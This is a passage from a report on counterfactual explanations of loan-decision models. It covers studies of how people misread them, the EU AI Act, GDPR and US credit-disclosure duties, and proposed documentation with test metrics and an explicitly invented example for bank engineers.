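Some participants saw only the explanation and a brief note on its meaning. Others also used the full chatbot, and a third group used a version that stated the explanation's limits but didn't offer another explanation. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants answered those six correctly.

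| Help during practice | Feature-importance chart | Feature-effect curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People's accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 68% to 80% for the feature-importance charts with the full chatbot, which suggests that they had understood something and had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of the benefit may still have come from extra time and attention, since the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study and were instructed to look for what the explanation could not provide.

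A brief note on what an explanation means did little to prevent these mistakes. Stating the explanation's limits helped much more, but people still missed half of them for the charts and two thirds for the curves. People did best when they also learned where to find the answer they wanted. For a counterfactual, this might mean telling the applicant that it doesn't rank her features by importance and also giving her a ranking.

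### Taking the model for the world

The applicant may also mistake a true statement about the model for a claim about causes in the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, from his level of education to whether he owned an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

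Participants rated how strongly they would recommend each step to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Those who had read the counterfactuals gave higher ratings than the other two groups. But they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than the group that had seen only the prediction did. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what causes a higher salary, not just about what is correlated with one. The effect was fairly small, and it was not significant for education and choice of sector, which people already believed to affect salaries.

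The researchers repeated the experiment with 271 people and found the effect again. Half of the participants also read a warning. In the version for people who saw counterfactuals, they read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations and not what causes higher salaries. People who saw counterfactuals with this warning made recommendations no stronger than those of people who had seen only the prediction.

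That is encouraging, but the study tested the warning under favourable conditions. The warning had a page to itself, and participants saw a reminder before they answered the questions. A line at the bottom of a bank's letter might have less effect. Participants were also using invented explanations to advise an imaginary friend, and had nothing to lose if they were wrong.

The same confusion can arise in medicine, where it could matter more. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot that turns counterfactuals from a heart disease model into advice for patients. One participant, playing a patient, replied, "I will try to follow these instructions to manage my health better." The model had learned from health survey records which characteristics go together with heart disease, so its counterfactuals show what would lower the predicted risk, which may not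 lower the real risk. Advice to drink less alcohol may well be sound, but the evidence for it has to come from medical research.

### The nearest change and the preferred one

A refused applicant may assume that the bank suggested a particular change because it is the easiest one for her. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the standard distance measure reflects what people prefer. The researchers showed 20 online workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two possible ways to get approval. They picked pairs for which the standard distance disagreed with their own estimate of how hard each change would be, so the results don't apply to counterfactuals in general. The workers chose the option with the smaller standard distance in about 64% of cases. The researchers' estimate matched the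 workers' choices in only 36%, which is worse than chance.

The workers had very different ideas of what was difficult. One would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than asked for a smaller loan, which the researchers had not expected. In a second study, 41 people each compared 25 pairs of options, and the researchers used their answers to calculate each person's weights for the five features. In a later session, participants preferred the option nearest by their own weights to the one nearest by the standard distance in 80% of cases.

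Participants also would not consider changes beyond certain limits. One ruled out raising their income by more than 20%, because that would require a new job. Rounding the figures made almost no difference to participants' choices. All these choices were hypothetical, and the researchers recruited partly through student mailing lists. Still, the results suggest that people differ too much for any single set of feature scales to suit everyone.

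People don't necessarily prefer the shortest explanation. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with only one. An applicant who receives a single change may therefore feel, often correctly, that the bank has left something out.

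High ratings are weak evidence that people have understood an explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, satisfaction was associated with trust, meaning the belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. An applicant can believe this and be highly satisfied with the advice, even if the bank's next model will reject them after they follow it.

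### Effects on accuracy and reliance

Counterfactuals could be worth giving despite these misreadings if they helped people make better decisions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Some participants received no explanation, while others received feature-importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each feature.

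When people could see the model's prediction and any explanation, those given ordinary counterfactuals made slightly smaller errors than those given no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Participants then guessed what the model would predict for further houses, and none of the explanations they had seen earlier improved their guesses. Finally, they chose between the model's estimate and their own. Those given ordinary counterfactuals did not choose the model's estimate significantly more often than those given no explanation.

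Counterfactuals with ranges led to smaller errors and more use of the model than no explanation did. The paper's tests showed no significant differences between the types of explanation, although it calls counterfactuals with ranges clearly superior to the others. With only about 60 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from ordinary counterfactuals.

Using a model more often helps only when its predictions are better than people's own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI, separates measures of reliance, such as how often people agree with the AI, from measures of appropriate reliance, such as how often they follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. In the house price experiment, people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgement, so using the model more was mostly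 sensible. With a poor model, the same behaviour would have made their estimates worse.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Warren, Byrne and Keane with more than 330 participants, in which counterfactuals helped people predict a system's decisions better than causal explanations or no explanation did. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* describes two other studies. Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals improved people's understanding of an AI's decisions but did not reliably increase their trust. Van der Waa and colleagues found that satisfaction and trust rose but accuracy did not improve significantly. A deployer that only asks people whether they trust an explanation could therefore reject one that improves understanding or accept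 one that does not improve accuracy.

Most of this evidence concerns counterfactual explanations in general, not the specific method a bank might use. Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 counterfactual methods in 2021 and found that researchers had tested only 21 on users and compared only 7 with another method in a user study.

The heart disease chatbot produced more favourable results. Between 82% and 94% of its 34 users completed each of three tasks, such as finding ways to reduce a patient's predicted risk, but it is unclear how much the counterfactuals contributed because there was no comparison group. Only 29% of users with little chatbot experience used the accompanying charts to check the advice, compared with 65% of more experienced users, although both groups trusted the system about equally. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that the novices relied on it too much, but they did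 not measure this directly.

### Inferences that a disclosure has to block

The experiments give direct evidence that at least some people draw the following conclusions from a correct counterfactual, none of which it supports:

- **The features in it mattered most.** Which features appear depends on the distance measure as well as the model.
- **A feature that has to increase counted against the person, and a feature left unchanged did not.** The second applicant's balance and the first applicant's income are counterexamples.
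- **Going further in the same direction is always safe.** The model may refuse people just beyond the counterfactual.
- **One of several suggested changes is enough.** The model may give the other output only if all of them happen together.
- **The change would improve the real outcome.** It might alter only the prediction, as when someone borrows money to raise their balance for a week.

The failures described in earlier sections suggest further conclusions to guard against, although these experiments did not test whether people draw them from counterfactuals:

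- **This is the easiest change, or the only one.** There are usually many others.
- **The same change would work for someone similar.** All nine interviewees made this kind of mistake with feature-effect curves, assuming that Alex's curves also applied to other people.
- **The bank will approve her once she has made the change.** It may have retrained its model by then, or her other features may have changed.
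- **A feature that the bank doesn't mention, such as sex, played no part.** Another correct counterfactual might change that feature.
- **The decision was right.** A counterfactual can be true of a model that is badly trained or has received the wrong data.

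## What the law requires providers and deployers to disclose

Whether the bank must warn its applicant against any of these conclusions depends on where she lives and how the bank made its decision. The main European and American rules all require some kind of explanation, but none mentions counterfactuals or expressly requires a statement of how reliable an explanation is.

| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
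| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation that controls the data processing | Person affected, on request | 25 May 2018 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender | Refused applicant | Already in force |
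| Colorado's amended AI law | Bank | Customer | 1 January 2027 |

### What a provider must tell a bank

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which under Annex III include those used to assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". According to Günther and colleagues, the instructions for use must, where applicable, describe the technical capabilities relevant to explaining an output and give deployers the information they need to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

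A counterfactual for one applicant can't meet this duty, which concerns the whole system. It is less clear whether the instructions must cover the reliability of the explanation method. Article 13 concerns the limits of the system's performance, which could just mean how well the model predicts repayment. But if the provider sells the model with a built-in explanation tool, the explanations are arguably part of the output that the bank has to interpret. The provider would then have to tell the bank, for example, which distance measure the search uses and whether its counterfactuals survive small changes in the input. A provider that supplies no such tool could rely on the words "where applicable" and omit this information. Günther and colleagues argue that their explanation cards would help providers comply, but the Act doesn't require such cards.

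Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation covers. Günther and colleagues give these dates.

The delay came about partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the Act. In October 2026, Günther and colleagues wrote that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing these standards. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard on transparency to follow yet, and nobody has officially settled how much Article 13 requires them to say about an explanation method.

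Many existing systems may be exempt from the requirement for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The provider can keep selling new copies under this exemption as long as the design stays the same. If a bank retrains such a system every year, whether the Act covers it may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

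### What a bank must tell the applicant under the AI Act

Article 86 gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

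A counterfactual alone probably doesn't disclose enough. If the bank only writes, "With a balance of $14,000 you would have received the loan," the applicant can't tell whether the model decided alone or advised a loan officer, so the bank hasn't explained the system's role. The bank may also have left out a main element of the decision, since her low income counted against her more than her low balance did.

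The wording allows the argument that an explanation isn't "meaningful" if it leads most readers to a false conclusion, but it sets no test for whether a counterfactual is stable or how long it will remain valid.

Whether banks already owe this explanation is also debatable. The 2026 regulation postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 isn't in that chapter and the regulation left it unchanged, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027, and that a model already in use stays exempt after that unless its design changes. An applicant could reply that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but didn't.

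Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. For fully automated decisions, that law is usually the GDPR.

### How different data would have changed the result

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which comes closer to approving counterfactual explanations than any other ruling or rule discussed here.

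The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled that the explanation was insufficient, and the court that had to enforce this ruling asked the Court of Justice what a sufficient explanation would contain.

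An expert appointed by the second court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also supply a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after, so that she could check the information.

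The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The court added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result.

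Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* takes that last point to mean that an explanation of this kind may be enough for credit scoring. On this reading, the court has more or less accepted what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is a little more cautious, saying only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The judgment also leaves the decision to the national court.

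Even on the generous reading, the sentence about the $14,000 balance looks too thin. It doesn't reveal that the bank used the applicant's income, and it describes one variation, not the extent to which variations matter. Under the bank's original rule, a better answer would be:

"We used your income and your account balance. With your present income, you would have needed a balance of at least $14,000. With your present balance, you would have needed an income of at least $70,000."

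The bank couldn't truthfully write this about the flexible model, which also approves her with a balance between $4,500 and $5,000. It would have to mention this separate range of approvals or fix the model. Asking for the extent of a variation can reveal irregularities that a single counterfactual doesn't show.

Some scholars doubt that explanations of this kind serve the law's purpose at all, though their doubts don't change what a bank has to send. The court said that the right is mainly meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Huang and Grote find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect the errors that someone might contest. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post about the ruling, reports similar criticism in other work from 2026, in which a Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" and three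 researchers in Germany argue that people can't use the most popular methods to find out whether the decisions about them were wrong.

### Accuracy and trade secrets

The GDPR ruling requires the explanation to be true. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the actual assessment produced its result. A bank would therefore be taking a serious risk if it passed on a language model's untested claim that $9,000 would have been enough. An explanation based on a simpler stand-in for the real model would be open to the same objection if the two models disagreed about the applicant.

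The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must be complete enough for the person to check that the decision was really based on it, because it feared that companies could otherwise give false information. The Court of Justice did not include this requirement in its answer. A separate part of Article 15 lets people check their personal data, which would help an applicant whose income the bank had recorded wrongly. But she has no general right to the information she would need to test the explanation herself.

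The court's wording also concerns how other data *would have* changed a past decision. It does not require the bank to say how long the advice will stay valid, whether a slightly different balance would also work, or how many other counterfactuals it could have sent.

Companies can't avoid explaining a decision by calling the model a trade secret. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The ruling rejects an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

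This matters for counterfactuals because the two variations above would reveal the bank's linear rule. The bank could ask an authority or court to protect that information, but it couldn't decide on its own to send nothing. Under the same procedure, the authority or court can examine other customers' data when they are needed to check an explanation, without necessarily passing them on.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

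In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. They do not require the lender to say what the applicant could change to be approved.

A counterfactual can supply a specific reason, such as "account balance too low", but not necessarily a principal one. If a lender copies its reasons from the counterfactual search, the feature scales, a technical setting, determine what it reports as the main reason for the refusal. To defend its notice, the lender would need separate evidence of how much each factor counted against the applicant. Even then, it would have some freedom to choose what to highlight, and Barocas and colleagues worry about that power.

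The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the first said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms if those reasons don't accurately reflect why they refused the applicant.

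The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the day the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but did not change the statute or the regulation. A new rule amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes listed in GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) concern other matters, such as the discouragement of applicants and policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group.

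The agency may since have returned to its earlier position. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that a circular of 5 May 2026 holds lenders fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons, even if their model is proprietary or impossible to interpret. This is a trade columnist's account, so lenders should find the circular before relying on the report. In either case, the regulation requires reasons, and the guidance concerns whether those reasons are accurate. Neither requires lenders to disclose how stable a reason is or how they selected it.

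The Federal Reserve also warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). PYMNTS adds that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. In the same month, the advocacy group Better Markets said that AI guidance from another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

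Some states go further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Banks will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, such as a wrongly entered income.

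## What the deploying engineer should be told

A bank that buys a loan model with a built-in counterfactual search has to choose the search's settings, decide which results go into letters to applicants, and notice when the results stop being reliable. It is unclear whether Article 13 of the AI Act entitles the bank's engineers to the information they need for this, but researchers have proposed several documents that would contain some of it.

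### Existing documents

The most detailed is the form that Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, designed to describe what an explanation method can do and under what conditions. It has 36 entries in five groups:

- functional: which models and data the method works with, and how long it takes
- operational: who the explanations are for and what people may use them for
- usability: whether an explanation is truthful, short, actionable and valid for similar cases
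- safety: what an explanation reveals about the model, and how stable it is
- validation: which user studies and experiments support the method.

Several entries in Sokol and Flach's sheets cover ways that counterfactuals fail. One covers whether similar people get similar explanations, whether the same input always gets the same explanation, and whether retraining the model on the same data changes the explanations. Another covers counterfactuals in regions with few training cases. Sokol and Flach want each sheet to state whether it describes the algorithm itself or a particular implementation, because an implementation can lose a guarantee that the algorithm has.

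Sokol and Flach completed a sheet for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. According to the sheet, LIME's explanations can change from run to run, nobody has studied their consistency, and the method does not account for where the training data lie. These limitations are probably the most useful part for an engineer. Sokol and Flach planned to cover Wachter's counterfactual method next. In his teaching slides, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, Sokol applies the sheet's entries to the sentence "Had you been 10 years younger, your loan application would be accepted." He rates this explanation as truthful about the model but not generalisable to other cases.

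A Fact Sheet describes a method in general, but the bank's problem may come from its own model and settings. Although the sheet could warn that a search sometimes ends where there are no data, the engineers would still have to find out that their model approves an isolated group of applicants with $4,500 in savings.

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) wrote *Saliency Cards* to help people choose between saliency methods, which score how important each part of an input was to the output. Two of the ten attributes on their cards apply equally well to counterfactuals: whether repeated runs agree, and how much the result depends on the user's settings. One popular saliency method compares an image with a neutral one, usually all black. On an X-ray where black pixels indicate a fracture, that default would make the fracture look unimportant. Default feature scales can mislead a bank in a similar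 way.

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people about the cards. The eight who had used saliency methods before had all chosen them partly because they were popular. The interviewees' needs conflicted. A radiologist wanted the same result every time, while a developer of saliency methods liked some variation because it can reveal several reasons for one output. A single overall grade would have been little help to either. The interviewees could pick a method within minutes using the cards, but the researchers did not test whether they then used it better.

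A third document comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a scorecard for explanations in medical devices, with four criteria that developers test in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: do small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same?
2. Plausibility: does it agree with what an expert would point to?
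3. Fidelity: does it reflect how the model works?
4. Usefulness: do clinicians do their task better or faster with it?

Developers can test the first three on stored data, so clinicians spend time only on methods that have passed. Lago and colleagues tested two heatmap methods for these three, using synthetic mammograms. When they lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably, although the model's accuracy stayed stable.

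"Plausibility" here means agreement with experts, not resemblance to real cases. The order of the tests can also hide a fault in the model. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that relies on patient information in the background of an image. A heatmap that highlights this information is faithful but implausible, so a developer who rejected implausible methods at the second step would lose the evidence of the fault. For counterfactuals, measuring plausibility and fidelity separately and reporting both is safer.

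Günther and colleagues propose cards for individual explanations. The cards are mostly for the people affected, but one example is for a doctor using SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. This card plots the contribution of age for the 50 most similar patients. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when only age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of getting older.

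*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviews eleven surveys of metrics for explainable AI (XAI) and finds that researchers use the same name for different calculations and often leave out the conditions under which a result holds. It proposes the XAI Evaluation Card, a template for documenting the metrics themselves. The card has fields for the property a metric should measure, its assumptions, its known failures and its "gaming risk", meaning the ways a method could score well without having that property.

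The next table shows which failures of counterfactuals an engineer could discover by reading a completed copy of each of the three documents that describe methods.

| Failure | Fact Sheet | Saliency Card | Lago and colleagues' scorecard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The counterfactual lies outside the data | Yes | No | No |
| Similar applicants get very different answers | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A new random seed changes the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
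| A retrained model refuses people who followed the advice | Partly | No | No |
| Nobody could follow the advice | Partly | No | No |
| The provider picked a convenient answer | No | No | No |
| The advice asks more of one group | No | No | No |
| Readers draw false conclusions | Yes, if it reports a suitable user study | Partly | Partly |

The Fact Sheet covers whether explanations stay similar when a model is retrained on the same data, but an applicant needs to know whether her old advice will work on a model trained on newer data. The Fact Sheet also covers whether advice is actionable, but not how many applicants have no way to change the decision. The XAI Evaluation Card would not directly reveal any of these failures, but it would help the engineer judge the figures in the other documents.

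There is little evidence that people use any of these documents widely. Sokol teaches with the Fact Sheets. In its public repository, *Saliency Cards*, mitvis accepts new cards and asks volunteers to run missing tests, giving the example that nobody had tested the XRAI method for sensitivity to the input. Gipiškis and Kurasova have so far only suggested ways their card could spread, such as through the reproducibility checklists that conferences already use. Model cards, which describe trained models, have been much more successful. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) attributes this to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which has built them into its pages. Counterfactual software might similarly produce most of a document automatically, since many entries are test results.

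### Purpose, settings and validity

None of these documents covers a specific counterfactual method running on a specific deployed model. A document that did could combine their entries with tests for the failures they miss. For most of the tests, the engineer needs a sample of n recently refused applicants whose data was not used to train the model or adjust the search.

The document should first state the claim that the explanations support, such as "this version of the model would approve this application with these changes", and then the uses that claim excludes. Both depend on what the explanations are for. *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, a survey of search methods, points out that an applicant can't act on advice to become younger, but a counterfactual that changes her age can still reveal bias. The document should therefore say that a search set up to give advice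 shouldn't be used to test for discrimination. Sokol and Flach also want an explicit warning whenever an explanation isn't causal.

The explanation specification comes next: the model version, search method, distance, constraints, seeds and ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues add that if a program stops after a time limit, its provider should report the hardware too. To test the specification, a second engineer reruns it and counts how many answers are identical. Anything below 100% means that the specification is incomplete or that the program has an uncontrolled source of randomness. The engineer then repeats the search with, say, 20 other seeds and reports

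share affected by the seed = applicants whose answer changes in at least one run / applicants with an answer

A fixed seed makes each letter reproducible, but this figure shows how many applicants got their particular advice by chance.

To measure validity, the engineer feeds each counterfactual back into the model exactly as it will appear in the letter, after rounding. Some searches also return nothing for some applicants, so the document needs two figures:

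answer rate = answers returned / n

validity = valid answers / answers returned

A provider could otherwise report 100% validity for a search that returns nothing for every difficult case. The provider should also report the median distance with these figures, because a search can also achieve perfect validity by proposing very large changes.

### Plausibility and stability

A plausibility score means little without a comparison. One option is to calculate each counterfactual's average distance to its ten nearest training cases with the desired outcome, then do the same for real cases with that outcome that were not in the training data. Let q be the distance that 95% of these real cases stay below. The engineer reports

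implausible share = counterfactuals with a distance above q / answers returned

By construction, 5% of real cases exceed q, so 5% is the natural benchmark for counterfactuals. If 30% of them exceed q, the search often produces cases unlike the real data. The engineer should also report how often a search without the plausibility filter finds a much closer counterfactual, because this can indicate a fault in the model.

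To test small input changes, the engineer makes several slightly altered copies of each application and searches again with the same seed. Lago and colleagues recommend changes that occur in practice. In their setting these are movements of the patient or a different radiation dose, and for a bank they might be a balance recorded a week later or an income rounded to the nearest $500. If z is an altered copy that the model still refuses and z′ is its counterfactual, the result for applicant i is

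shift = the largest d(xᵢ′, z′) among the copies

The document should give the median shift and the value that 5% of applicants exceed. It should also give the share of applicants for whom the advice switches to different features, since many people would notice this more than a change in the amount.

The stability region answers a more practical question, namely how far an applicant can miss the target and still get the loan. As Günther and colleagues recommend, the document should give the region's size, which is exact for a single decision tree. For other models, the engineer can choose a box that covers ordinary changes, such as two more years of age and an income up to 5% lower, and test random points in it. If the model approves all of 1,000 points, there is 95% confidence that it refuses less than about 0.3% of the box. This is not a guarantee, since a narrow strip of refusals could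 still pass unnoticed. The document should therefore say whether someone proved the limits or only sampled them, and report

share with enough room = counterfactuals whose box passes / answers returned

### Retraining

The survival test measures how much of today's advice will work on tomorrow's model. The engineer trains the model again in the ways the bank expects to, with other seeds, resampled data and newer data, and checks the old counterfactuals on each new version:

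survival = counterfactuals valid on both the old and the new model / counterfactuals valid on the old model

The engineer should get separate results for each kind of retraining because, as Kostrzewa and Zięba found, advice that still works after small parameter changes can fail when the bank retrains the model from new starting weights.

A bank that has kept its old models can also run a more realistic test by generating counterfactuals for last year's applicants with last year's model and checking them on this year's model. This covers everything that changed in between, including changes in the applicants and the bank's lending policy that artificial retraining might miss. But it covers only one year, and unusually little may have changed in that year.

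### Feasibility, selection and groups

To find infeasible advice, the engineer writes down the limits that apply to everyone, including links between features, and checks every answer against them. For each applicant who has received no feasible advice, the recourse verification test of Kothari and colleagues can then show whether any exists. This gives three figures:

infeasible share = answers that break a limit / answers returned

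fixed share = refused applicants for whom no permitted change works / n

missed share = refused applicants who have an option that the search didn't find / n

When a search finds no way for an applicant to change the model's prediction, the bank needs to know whether the search missed an option or none exists. A better search can help in the first case, but in the second the applicant needs a different model or a human decision. The document should list inconclusive results separately.

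For the selection rule, the engineer recomputes all the candidates and counts how often the issued answer wasn't the highest-ranked. Ties matter too. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that a ranking doesn't discriminate well enough between candidates, because the arbitrary rule for breaking ties then determines many of the explanations. The document should therefore report

tie rate = applicants with more than one top-ranked candidate / applicants with an answer

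A log of the other settings the provider tried would also help. The provider could still omit some, but that would be a specific lie that a former employee or a saved file could expose.

Most of these figures can differ between groups, so the engineer should calculate them separately for each group that the law or the bank's own policy protects. This includes the distance, because two groups can get equally valid advice while one has to save five times as much. Testing only the obvious groups can miss a problem that affects, for example, young women but not young people or women in general. AutoFair's *HumanCompatible.Explain Documentation* describes FACTS, a tool that uses counterfactuals to evaluate fairness across subgroups and works with any kind of model.

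### User tests, language models and updates

User tests should use the exact letter that applicants will receive. Participants should judge statements about the letter as true, false or impossible to tell, and the document should report the share who judge each one correctly. If the explanation is meant to help loan officers, comparing their decisions with and without it is more informative, as Lago and colleagues suggest for clinicians. Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing is not enough, because Sokol and Flach cite research in which merely presenting an explanation made people more likely to believe it. They also advise against making participants pick the best of several explanations unless participants can answer that none is useful.

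If a language model writes its own counterfactuals, the engineer also needs the flip rate, with each changed application in a new conversation:

flip rate = counterfactuals for which the model gives the promised answer / counterfactuals requested

If the deployed system uses random sampling, the engineer should submit each application several times and count a flip only when, say, at least nine out of ten runs give the promised answer. The size of the proposed change also matters, since a model can achieve a high flip rate by always proposing a very large one.

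Sokol and Flach recommend giving each sheet a version number. The sheet for a deployed method also needs to list the events that make its figures out of date. Retraining is the obvious one, but a software update can change the search, and a bank that recalculates its feature scales from new customers changes the distance even if the model stays the same. A regular check on recent applicants would catch unplanned changes.

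### An invented example

The following entries describe an imaginary bank's loan model and a sample of 220 refused applicants. All the figures are invented. The last column shows whether a field comes from a published proposal for documenting or disclosing explanations or is inferred from the failures described earlier. "Both" means that a proposal covers part of the field. The formulas and cut-offs above are mostly suggestions, even for the published fields.

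| Field | Invented entry | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim and excluded uses | Version 4.2 would approve the application with these changes. Not for ranking reasons, predicting repayment or testing for discrimination. | Published: Sokol and Flach |
| Specification | Full settings attached. A rerun reproduced all 220 results. Other seeds changed 18 of 200 answers (9%). | Published: Hinns and colleagues |
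| Validity and answer rate | Answers for 200 of 220 (91%), all valid after rounding. Median distance 1.3. | Both |
| Plausibility | 16 of 200 (8%) beyond the limit that 5% of real cases exceed. | Published: Sokol and Flach |
| Small input changes | Target balance shifts by $200 (median); by more than $4,100 for 5% of applicants. | Published: Sokol and Flach; Lago and colleagues |
| Survival | 188 of 200 (94%) on a model trained on newer data. Lowest of ten retrainings: 162 of 200 (81%). | Inferred |
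| Stability regions | 150 of 200 (75%) allow a 5% fall in income. Sampled, not proved. | Published: Günther and colleagues |
| Feasibility | 6 of 200 answers (3%) break a limit. Of 220 applicants, 14 have no option, the search missed one for 8, and 4 are inconclusive. | Both |
| Selection rule | Fewest changes, then distance. All 200 answers ranked first. Ties for 62 (31%). Provider tried three distance measures. | Both |
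| Groups | Survival: 34 of 40 for under-30s (85%), 154 of 160 for others (96%). | Inferred |
| User tests | 31 of 50 people (62%) knew that the letter doesn't rank the reasons for refusal. | Published: Sokol and Flach; Lago and colleagues |
| Version and retesting | Document version 3. Retest after retraining, a software update or new feature scales, or if monthly survival falls below 90%. | Both |
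| Flip rate | Not applicable, since the system does not use a language model. | Inferred |

An engineer could start with the 19 people who got the user-test question wrong, since rewriting the letter might fix that. Helping the 14 applicants without options would be harder.

### How sure the figures are

In the example, 188 of 200 counterfactuals survived, but another 200 applicants would have given a slightly different result. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a share p measured on n cases:

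(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

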